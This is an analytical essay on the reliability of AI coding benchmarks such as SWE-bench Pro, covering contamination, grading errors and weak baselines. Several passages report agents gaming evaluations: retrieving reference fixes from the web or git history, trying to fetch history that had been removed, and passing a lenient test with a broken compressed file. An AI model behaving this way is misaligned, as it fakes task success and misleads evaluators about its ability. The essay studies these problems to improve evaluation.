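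Developers' own scaffolds push scores up further. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Morph, a company that sells access to models, gives 56.4% from OpenAI and 41.0% from Scale. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists 52% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so about half of the rise happened within roughly two months of the paper. According to Wombatech, Anthropic got the 80.3% by running Claude Fable 5 in its own scaffold, so the scores at the start and end of the rise don't measure the same thing. The best score on Scale's leaderboard at the time was 59.1%, but Fable 5 isn't on that leaderboard, so we don't know what it would have scored there.

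Models certainly improved as well. The best evidence comes from the commercial set, whose code is not on the web. The best score on it rose from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% in September 2026, according to Morph. More generous settings explain some of that 34-point increase too, but probably not all of it, since the same change of settings on the public set raised GPT-5's score by 18.5 points and Sonnet 4's by 25.

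Part of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks. Cognition, which makes coding agents, trains its models on its own repository tasks. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, it reports checking that none of them came from the repositories in SWE-bench Pro. This check prevents accidental contamination with benchmark answers, but the training may still teach skills that are more useful on benchmarks than elsewhere.

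Contamination probably contributed too, since OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation on this benchmark. Scores far above 70% also hint at contamination, because a model that knows only what the tasks state should have trouble reaching them if most of the broken tasks reject correct solutions. This evidence is weak, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass, and a model can sometimes guess what an unfair test requires.

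Nobody has published an estimate of how many points contamination added. Scale could help estimate this by comparing models' scores on the public set with their scores on the held-out set, which mirrors the public one but whose tasks have never been released. A model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have learned something about those tasks in particular. But Scale reserves the held-out set for internal use and doesn't plan to put the results on its leaderboards.

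### What private tasks can and cannot show

Models do worse on the commercial set than on the public one. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 fell from 23.3% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 17.8%. Among the 2026 models that Scale ran with the same scaffold on both sets, the drop ranged from 4.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.7 for GPT-5.4. (Morph's table shows much larger drops for some older models, such as 42.7% to 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. These seem to compare the generous later runs on public tasks with the original runs on private ones.)

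Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater complexity of company codebases, while Scale Labs puts more weight on the models not having seen the code. The scores fit either explanation, because the two sets differ in both respects. This hardly matters to someone choosing a model for a private codebase, since their own code will also be unfamiliar to the model and perhaps complex. It matters a great deal to someone measuring contamination, because the drop alone doesn't show how much of the public score the models owe to leaked answers.

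Outsiders can't check private tasks. OpenAI was able to find the broken tasks in the public set because anyone can read it. The commercial set went through similar preparation and could have just as many broken tasks, but only Scale can check.

Companies' own benchmarks are harder still to assess. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE", an internal benchmark on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about the tasks or how they were vetted. Even an honest company may favour its own model in such a test, for instance by dropping tasks that seem broken because its model fails them. Ganhotra argues that internal benchmarks should come with the same information as public ones, including the results of audits and leakage checks.

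A private benchmark also becomes less secret as it is used. To test a commercial model, the benchmark's owner normally has to send the tasks to the model's developer and rely on the developer not to train on them.

### Looking up the answer during the test

Run-time leakage occurred before agents could browse the web. Users who report a bug sometimes suggest how to fix it, and SWE-bench gives the model the full text of their reports. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined the tasks that GPT-4 had solved with the SWE-agent scaffold. In 32.7% of them, the issue or its comments contained the solution. In another 31.1%, the tests were too weak to show that the patch was correct. Excluding these tasks lowered the score from 12.5% to 4.0%.

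The corrected figure is probably too low, since the team examined only successes, and removing successes can only reduce a score. GPT-4 might also have solved some of the tasks without the hint. The tasks are realistic, since a developer who receives a bug report containing a good suggestion is free to use it, but they are weak evidence that the model can find a solution for itself.

A repository normally includes its whole history, so agents can also find the fix there if the benchmark's designers don't remove everything after the starting point. SWE-bench had this flaw. On Hacker News, two commenters who identified themselves as members of its team called it "a classic bug" that they had since patched, and said that only more recent models seemed to exploit it. SWE-bench Pro had the same problem. Morph cites a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 used the history to find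 the answer in 21 of 100 tasks.

The third route is the web. The most detailed figures come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at maximum effort. A second model read the task and everything the agent had done, without knowing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved it. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's history.

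In one case from another benchmark, the agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, but the bug didn't appear because the copy of the program on the test machine was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem, and only then went looking for the solution.

Cursor then repeated the test in a sealed environment. The agents got the starting version of a repository without its history, and could reach only the sites that host standard packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

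If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes came from retrieval, they account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points. So the model could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without copying the answer. The 63% is the share of passing runs that provide no evidence of the model's ability to fix the bug. The 14.1-point drop is a better estimate of how much the open environment inflated the score, but even that may be too high, because an agent without the web also loses documentation and other legitimate help.

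The 87.1% also doesn't measure how inflated the published scores are. Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4.8, as listed by Morph, is 69.2%, below even Cursor's sealed result. Cursor used copies of the test environments from before a fix that removed later history, and Jain notes that agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

Leakage can change models' rankings as well as their scores. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages. After sealing, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. The GPT models mostly lost between one and four points.

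Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings. It competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it recommends non-public evaluations such as its own CursorBench, which outsiders can't inspect. It also doesn't report checking the auditing model's verdicts against human ones. But the biggest drop on SWE-bench Pro was for Cursor's own product, and The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also found some models copying fixes from the project history and then stopped using SWE-bench Pro.

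The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also found agents using the history and the web. Its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hid the history, blocked GitHub and ran every model in the same simple scaffold. Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that CAIS lists as Anthropic's own result. This fits Cursor's finding that the model hardly depended on leaks, even though the March bug report showed it using them.

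The CAIS results also show that leakage isn't always the largest distortion. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored 37.4% in the simple scaffold and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex, with the same leaks closed in both. That 14.7-point gap is about as large as the drop Cursor measured for Opus 4.8. The full GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in Codex with the leaks closed, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI had reported. With 731 tasks, a 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

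### What sealing costs

Developers routinely search the web, so a test that blocks web access measures a somewhat different job. How much this matters depends on the bug. If the fault is in an open-source library, a good developer would check whether the maintainers had already fixed it. But a new fault in a company's own code has no existing fix to find, so an agent that passed the test by retrieving fixes has not shown that it could repair such a fault.

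Designers can block only some access, but a narrower block leaves more gaps. Cursor cut off nearly everything, while CAIS blocked only GitHub's sites and warned that stronger models might find other ways in. Superconductor, a software company, had to seal a benchmark built from its own past code changes, which shows that an in-house test set can leak too. It blocked GitHub and removed the later history, but kept the earlier history and the normal version-control tools so that agents could still work much as a developer would. A new audit of the logs found no further use of the later changes, though two agents, both from Cursor, tried to fetch more history when they noticed that it had been cut off.

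Scale has since chosen the stricter approach. According to Morph, Scale's second version of SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2026, has 642 public tasks and keeps the agent offline. Its scores are not comparable with earlier ones, so they cannot extend the record of progress that made the old benchmark useful.

### Tasks written from scratch

A model cannot memorise or look up the fix for a problem that has never come up before, so the agent can keep its internet connection. When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it called for such benchmarks and asked that experienced developers write them specifically to test models. Since the tests would not come from an existing code change, the developers could also write them to accept any valid solution.

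DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in May 2026, is an early example. Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of SWE-bench Pro. Published descriptions differ on where its tasks come from. According to AI Productivity, the designers wrote all of them from scratch for 91 repositories, and the solutions need 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes examples drawn from private codebases and vetted by experts. Either origin would make contamination unlikely at first, but only writing the tasks from scratch would rule out an existing solution.

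Writing tasks by hand is expensive, as OpenAI acknowledged in February when it called private authorship "resource-intensive". DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, too wide to separate most leading models. Invented tasks may also resemble real work less than bug reports do, because their authors decide what counts as a typical problem. The protection against contamination ends once the solutions are published or users post their own, because later models can then train on them.

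## How often do graders reject right solutions or accept wrong ones?

Even a task that no model has seen before needs a reliable grader. Hidden tests that developers wrote for their own fixes can reject right solutions or accept wrong ones.

OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. A user had complained that pylint's diagram tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test checks what its code does. Such tests are over-strict because they require an implementation detail that the task never stated.

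A task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, is underspecified. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), and a user reported that it misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The model receives only this report, but the developer's pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described in the report and then failed the tests for the other two.

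Tests can also be too lenient. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the model has to add a cache (a store of recent results, which saves fetching them again) to Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the tests cover only what happens when the cache runs into an error, so a "cache" that never stores anything passes them.

### What grading errors do to a score

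Suppose a model truly solves a share p of the tasks. Let r be the chance that the grader rejects a right solution, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The model's score is then

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

where the first term counts right solutions that pass and the second counts wrong solutions that pass.

If a grader rejects 20% of right solutions (r = 0.20) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (a = 0.10), a model that truly solves 70% of the tasks scores 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%. A model that truly solves 20% scores 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 24%. The grader understates the stronger model's solve rate, overstates the weaker one's, and shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 35. The two errors cancel when the true solve rate p equals a/(a + r), which is one third here.

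The two models are still ranked correctly if r and a are the same for both and add up to less than 1. But r and a often differ between models, for example when only one model can reproduce the name `get_annotation` from its training data.

Most audits of lenient tests report the share of passing solutions that are wrong, which is (1 − p)a/q, rather than a itself. With the grader above, that share is 5% for the strong model and 33% for the weak one. A finding that a third of one model's passing solutions are wrong therefore can't be applied to a better model, even on the same benchmark.

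### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Of these, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 were underspecified and 7 had other problems.

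The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people sometimes quote it for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16% of Verified's 500. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher, but it is surely far below 59%, because unfair tests make models fail and OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had failed. For the same reason, the audit was unlikely to find low-coverage tests. o3 would tend to pass a task with lenient tests every time, so the task would never have entered the sample.

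OpenAI overstates the difficulty of at least some of the flawed tasks when it describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human. Claude Mythos scored 93.9% on Verified, which is about 470 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the 82 flawed ones, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. It may have memorized the missing details in training or inferred them from the conventions of the surrounding code.

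The second audit, in July 2026, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI first ran an automatic filter on each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of the 286 followed. In one, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

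The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the filter's analysis, though only after forming their own view. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those are missing from both counts. Most of the disagreement was about low-coverage tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

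Some of the flaws are tiny. In one task, the model has to write out a table of contents, and the instructions say to start each line with one space. The hidden tests require two spaces, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

### How a model scored 80.3% with 30% of the tasks broken

Some of the broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests have low coverage, but these explain only part of the score. About 170 broken tasks have some other main flaw by the agents' count, and about 180 by the engineers' count. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 75% to 77%. The model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the auditors thought would reject a correct solution.

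The model in the 80.3% run may have guessed or remembered what the tests wanted, but it could also have copied the answer. Even an over-strict test accepts the reference patch, because the developer wrote the test for that patch, so an agent that finds the patch online also gets any names the task description left out. When Dan and colleagues prepared a new version of the benchmark, they found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, easily enough to close the gap. But Dan and colleagues don't name the model, and nobody has shown that the 80.3% run involved copying, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

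### How many right solutions fail on an unstated detail?

Counting flawed tasks gives only a rough estimate of r, because many right solutions pass flawed tasks anyway. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) goes further by regrading solutions that had failed.

The researchers first gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the description and tests of every task in Verified and the public part of Pro. They asked the models to imagine competent developers each writing a correct fix without seeing the tests, and to judge whether all those fixes would pass. A task counted as over-strict only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks set aside for checking, the pair flagged 89% of those that human auditors had found over-strict and 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, so the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

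The pair flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. This is more than OpenAI found, probably because the standard is stricter. A single reasonable fix that fails the tests is enough to flag a task, even if most developers would have made the choice that the tests require. In one flagged Django task, the issue describes a form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the fixed code to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

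The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed solutions were right, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests wherever it also classified them as too strict. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the reference patch and the solutions that had already passed. When the researchers regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed.

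Loosening any test lets more patches through. As a control, the researchers had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and most of the ones the researchers inspected there fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% will be wrong in the same way. In one pylint task, the original test expects a particular folder for stored data, while the loosened test accepts any full path containing "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. One model also served as both a judge and the editor of the tests, so it was partly confirming its own verdicts.

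The 61% is therefore an upper bound. If all those patches were right, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks (up to 12 percentage points), and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Overly strict tests may thus affect comparisons between systems as well as their scores.

### How many wrong solutions pass?

Researchers have worried about lenient tests for longer than about overly strict ones. In 2023 EvalPlus added many more tests to HumanEval, and UTBoost later added tests written by a language model to SWE-bench. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) found a simpler fault in SWE-bench's grading. The grading used only the test files that the developer's change had added or edited, so a patch could break a test elsewhere in the project and still count as a success.

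They also built a tool, PatchDiff, that generates tests on which a model's patch and the reference patch behave differently. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. Of the differing patches they reviewed by hand, they confirmed only 28.6% as wrong and could not judge most of the rest. This problem affects every study that defines correctness by the reference patch.

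In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger problem on Verified. Their program adds tests for code that the existing tests never reach, then writes plausible but wrong patches and further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected one in five of the previously accepted patches from the 30 best agents. In a sample of 100 rejected patches described in the conference slides, 46% had faulty logic, 29% fixed the main case but missed related code, and the rest confused data types or mishandled extreme values.

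The most extensive audit is *TestJack*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They collected 4,487 runs in which a recent model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had passed a task, and had an AI agent examine each one. The agent lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the submitted code might violate, and writes a test for the suspected fault. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. To avoid penalising a solution merely for being different, a second agent judges the tests by the description alone and discards any that check for something the task didn't require.

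| Benchmark | Passing runs | Judged wrong | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench (coding tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon (two tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

Across all five benchmarks, the audit rejected 34.4% of the successes. DeepSWE accounted for 80% of the rejected runs, so the figures for each benchmark are more useful than the average.

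DeepSWE's 43.5% is surprising because its designers wrote the tests specifically for the benchmark. Writing tests by hand evidently does not guarantee good coverage. In one of the blatant failures, the task required compressed snapshots of a program's state, but the tests checked only that one file was smaller than another. The agent cut the end off a valid compressed file, which left it unreadable. Other failures involve rare cases that a busy programmer might also miss, such as assigning a list to a reversed copy of itself. Missing one requirement is enough for rejection, and large tasks have more requirements to miss. This probably explains some of the difference between DeepSWE and Verified, where many fixes are a line or two long.

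The audit examined only successes, so it could only lower scores. Its verdicts also depend on the procedure. In a smaller version, Yao and colleagues audited a few runs per task and applied the resulting tests to all the others. On three of the benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 runs. The full audit rejected 1,265, including only about half of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. If so, whether a solution is wrong often depends on how the task is interpreted, and the 43.5% is only a rough estimate.

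Yu and colleagues' figure of one in five is probably too high for a related reason. Yao and colleagues point out that *SWE-ABS* takes its expected results from the reference patch, so its tests can reject a solution for not matching the exact wording of an error message that the task didn't specify. Yao and colleagues' figure for Verified is 7.6%, but it comes from a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than the 30 leaderboard submissions.

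On Verified, the two kinds of error partly offset each other. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, the average top-30 submission passes about 75% of the tasks, and loosening the overly strict tests would add at most about 9 points. If one success in five is wrong, removing the wrong ones subtracts 15 points, which leaves a corrected score of about 69%. If only 7.6% are wrong, it subtracts 6 points and leaves about 78%. So it isn't clear whether Verified's tests raise or lower the best systems' scores overall. The evidence that scores are inflated is stronger for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, but it comes largely from one audit.

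Other recent benchmarks have grading errors. *Veritas* (2026) audited official graders and found that in Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own grading program, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at the command line, the graders for 6 of 66 tasks accepted an output that the auditors had deliberately damaged.

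### Grading by text similarity or by another model

Some answers, such as a model's summary of a function, can't be tested by running them. Researchers have traditionally graded such answers by comparing them with one written by a person. BLEU, the best-known of these measures, counts the short sequences of words that the two texts share. Many studies have used it for code too, but buggy code can get a high score, because the bug may be as small as `a > b` in place of `a >= b`, and correct code can get a very low one, because two correct sorting functions can have hardly any text in common.

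The newer alternative is to have a language model judge the answer. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with human ratings on three tasks: translating code between programming languages, generating code from a description, and summarising code. For each task, two programmers each rated the same 150 answers, collected from 12 models, on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives each method's correlation with the programmers' average rating, where 1 means perfect agreement on the answers' relative scores and 0 means none. The last column gives the correlation between the two programmers' ratings.

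| Task | Best text-similarity measure | Best model judge | Between the two programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Generating code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Summarising code | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

For translation, the model judge came close to the level of agreement between people, though the comparison slightly favors the judge because an average of two ratings is steadier than either one alone. A judge can compare the translation directly with the original program, whereas a text measure depends on a reference translation that may take a different approach. For code generation, the judge had almost no advantage over text measures. Those tasks mostly required calling the right functions from a project with the right arguments, so similarity to the human solution was quite informative. For summaries, the judge was worse than counting shared words. Wang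 and colleagues suspect that many of the summaries explained the code line by line without saying what it was for, and that the judges didn't mark them down.

The judges were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do much better. But the results are a good reason to check a judge on the particular task before relying on it, because a high correlation with human scores on translation did not mean a high one on summaries. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would still correlate perfectly with human scores, but a benchmark with a pass mark would accept too many answers. When the researchers asked the judges to pick the better of two answers, swapping the order of the answers often changed the verdict.

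Most prominent coding benchmarks don't use model judges. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines the nine benchmarks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google used for their latest models in October 2026. Six grade only with tests or other fixed checks. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas add a model judge for qualities that tests can't easily capture, such as whether a change follows the project's conventions. In Vibe Code Bench, the model builds a web application, and an AI agent tries it out in a browser by working through a set of planned uses. Each use counts as a success if at least 90% of its steps work, so the grader can accept an application with known faults.

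### Repairing the graders

The simplest repair is to remove bad tasks, as OpenAI did when it made Verified, but Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that OpenAI's reviewers missed many. Removal can also bias the result. If auditors examine only the tasks that a model failed and drop the flawed ones, the model's score will rise, even if just as many of the tasks it passed are flawed.

Adding tests keeps the tasks, but each new test can be too strict, as with *SWE-ABS*. Loosening tests risks accepting wrong solutions. Dan and colleagues therefore left nearly all the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro unchanged and rewrote the task descriptions to match them. In a task from a security scanner, for example, the program had to list installed applications and use the folder name if it couldn't read an application's own name. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the tests required `Sample`. No system had solved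 the task. After the researchers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

For tasks flagged in Dan and colleagues' audits, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch wrote a solution from the new description. The new description went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. More than half of the repairs only changed grading files, for instance to run fewer irrelevant tests, so these counts don't mean that two thirds of the benchmark was broken. The 141 tasks whose main fault was a requirement missing from the description bear most directly on fairness.

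The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. A score that high would be impossible if the tests often rejected right solutions, so the repair clearly fixed that problem. The score is much weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong solutions. The engineers generally didn't write new tests, and they repaired or removed only 34 tasks, less than 5% of the benchmark, for having insufficient tests. Yao and colleagues had rejected 29% of the solutions that passed the original tests. Even if only half of those rejections were right, many lenient tests probably remain in the new version.

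Nearly all recent audits use AI agents to find suspicious tasks, because having experts read everything is slow and expensive. The agents are useful but make many mistakes. In Dan and colleagues' review, engineers rejected the agents' complaints about 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which counting every flag on a defective task as a correct detection overstated such agents' success by up to 54 points, presumably because the agents had often flagged the task for the wrong reason. Agents that write whole graders are no more reliable. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents had to turn written specifications into automatic checks, and none produced reliable ones for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. Their false alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification, a flaw also found in developers' tests.

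A more radical proposal is to replace tests with mathematical proof. A proof can cover every input, not just the few that a test tries, so it would rule out wrong solutions that happen to pass. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* applies this to real bugs from SWE-bench, after earlier work showed that it can work on tasks designed for it. However, a proof only shows that code meets a formal specification, which someone still has to write from a user's loosely worded complaint. If they add a detail that the user never mentioned, right solutions will be rejected, as happened with `get_annotation`.

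## Are new techniques compared with strong enough alternatives?

A reliable grader can measure how many tasks a system solves. Many papers also claim that a new technique solves more tasks than the alternatives, and that claim depends just as much on the alternatives chosen. Even a real lead over the baseline may come from a newer model, more attempts or more careful tuning rather than from the paper's idea. Researchers who pick their own baseline also have little reason to strengthen it.

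### What a fair baseline needs

The baseline should use the same model, data and tools as the new technique. Researchers can accidentally compare different models by copying a score from a rival's paper or a leaderboard, since that score may come from an older model. If the technique can run the project's tests and the baseline has only the text of the task, a gap in their scores may show only that running tests is useful.

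Computing budgets are harder to match. Many techniques have the model try several times and keep the best answer, or have several copies of it check each other's work. Extra attempts can raise a score on their own, as the HumanEval results for 100 attempts showed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) held the coding agent and the model fixed and found a correlation of 0.55 between a run's score and the share of its computing budget that it used. This is a good reason to match budgets, though it doesn't prove that more computing causes better scores, since an agent whose search is going well may just carry on.

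Wang et al. (2026), in *CodeTeam*, did so for a system in which several agents plan, write and check an entire repository. The planning and checking make it roughly 4.3 times as expensive in computing time as a simpler set-up. When a single agent got the same computing time, it passed 45.8% of the tests, against 48.3% for the team. So the team kept a lead of about 2.5 points, smaller than its lead over rivals on their usual budgets. (Neither produced a repository that fully met its task in any of 520 attempts.)

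Uneven prompt tuning can also distort a comparison. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that prompt formatting alone can shift scores on code translation benchmarks by up to 40%. A team that carefully refines its own prompts but not the baseline's can therefore report a large gain even if its technique has no benefit.

The comparison should also include the simplest method that someone might seriously use, because beating a complicated method doesn't show that the complexity is necessary. Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to look for a baseline that uses fewer resources and, even when their own tool performs better, to discuss whether the gain justifies the extra resources.

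### Simple methods against deep learning, and then against agents

The problem is older than language models. In 2016 a research team trained a deep neural network to classify pairs of questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, as duplicates, directly linked, indirectly linked or unrelated. The network had an F1 score of 0.841, compared with 0.656 for the baseline, an older kind of classifier called a support vector machine. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

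Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Easy over Hard*, kept the same data and type of classifier, but had a simple search program choose the classifier's four main settings. The classifier's F1 rose to 0.899, higher than the network's. The search took 10 minutes, compared with 14 hours for the network. Their own version of the untuned classifier scored 0.650, almost the same as the original baseline, so the settings seem to explain the improvement. Because they did not tune the network and took its scores from the earlier paper, the result is only weak evidence that the older method is better. It is still strong evidence that the published comparison could not support the case for deep learning. A follow-up that Menzies co-wrote, *500+ Times Faster Than Deep Learning* (Majumder, Balaji and colleagues, 2018), describes a method that came within 2% of the network's F1 and trains over 500 times faster.

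Something similar happened with coding agents in 2024, when researchers were building increasingly elaborate scaffolds for SWE-bench that let the model decide what to do next. The standard baseline without such an agent was the file-lookup scaffold with which GPT-4 had solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite. SWE-agent solved 18.0% with the same model, so most of the progress seemed to come from letting the model choose its own steps.

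*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides a stronger baseline in which a fixed program, rather than the model, chooses each step. The program has the model narrow the search from files to functions to lines, then write 40 candidate patches and tests that try to reproduce the bug. It discards patches that do badly on these tests or make existing tests fail, and submits the most common remaining patch. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of the tasks at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task.

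This showed that autonomy wasn't necessary for the best open-source result of the time, but not that agents were useless. Agentless was allowed many attempts, and Xia and colleagues took the rival scores from leaderboards and papers instead of rerunning the systems. The best open-source agent on GPT-4o solved 92 tasks to Agentless's 96, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and one commercial system had a reported score of 38% with the same model.

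The simplest serious alternative has also changed since then. The 100-line scaffold that reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 is a minimal agent that leaves the decisions to the model. A researcher who proposes an elaborate new system today should probably compare it with a similarly simple agent.

### One prompt against 35 techniques

Salsabil and colleagues tested a baseline with no tools and no second attempt. They started with the 133 papers at ICSE 2026 that introduced a technique based on a language model. They excluded papers without public materials, papers whose evaluation they couldn't repeat automatically, and 19 papers whose large inputs made them too expensive to test. They then randomly selected 35 of the remaining 47.

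For each paper, they gave a language model the text and at least one example input with its correct output, and had it write two prompts. One described only the task, and the other also described the steps of the paper's technique. They didn't refine either prompt after seeing how it performed. They ran each prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026, with a single call per input, and graded the answers by the paper's own method. They compared the better prompt's score with the paper's published score for its technique, which usually used an older model.

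The prompt won in 13 cases and lost in 13. In the other 9 it did better on some datasets or measures and worse on others. The results differed a lot between tasks. (Some papers count under two tasks, so the rows add up to 40.)

| Task | Prompt won | Mixed | Prompt lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Repair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bug finding | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Test generation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
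| Log analysis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Formalising requirements | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Impact analysis | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Results also varied with the strategy behind each technique. The prompt beat all three techniques that generate many candidates and select one, and five of the nine that split the model's reasoning into stages or among several agents. It beat only one of the eight that supply extra facts about the project, such as which functions depend on each other, and only one of the five that rely on rules or procedures for a specialised field. Of the nine that feed test results or error messages back to the model, it beat three, lost to three and had mixed results against three.

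Some of the gaps were very large in both directions:

| What the technique does | Its model | Measure | Technique | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes Java functions | GPT-4.1-mini | pass@1 | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Repairs faulty programs | DeepSeek-V3 | pass@1 | 45.9% | 72.0% |
| Traces dependences in incomplete code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 (× 100) | 90.8 | 43.1 |
| Reviews code for security problems | CodeLlama-7B | F1 (× 100) | 72.0 | 36.6 |

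### Are 37% to 63% of techniques replaceable?

Salsabil and colleagues conclude that a single prompt can effectively replace between 37% and 63% of recent techniques. The lower figure counts the 13 wins out of 35, and the upper one adds the 9 mixed results.

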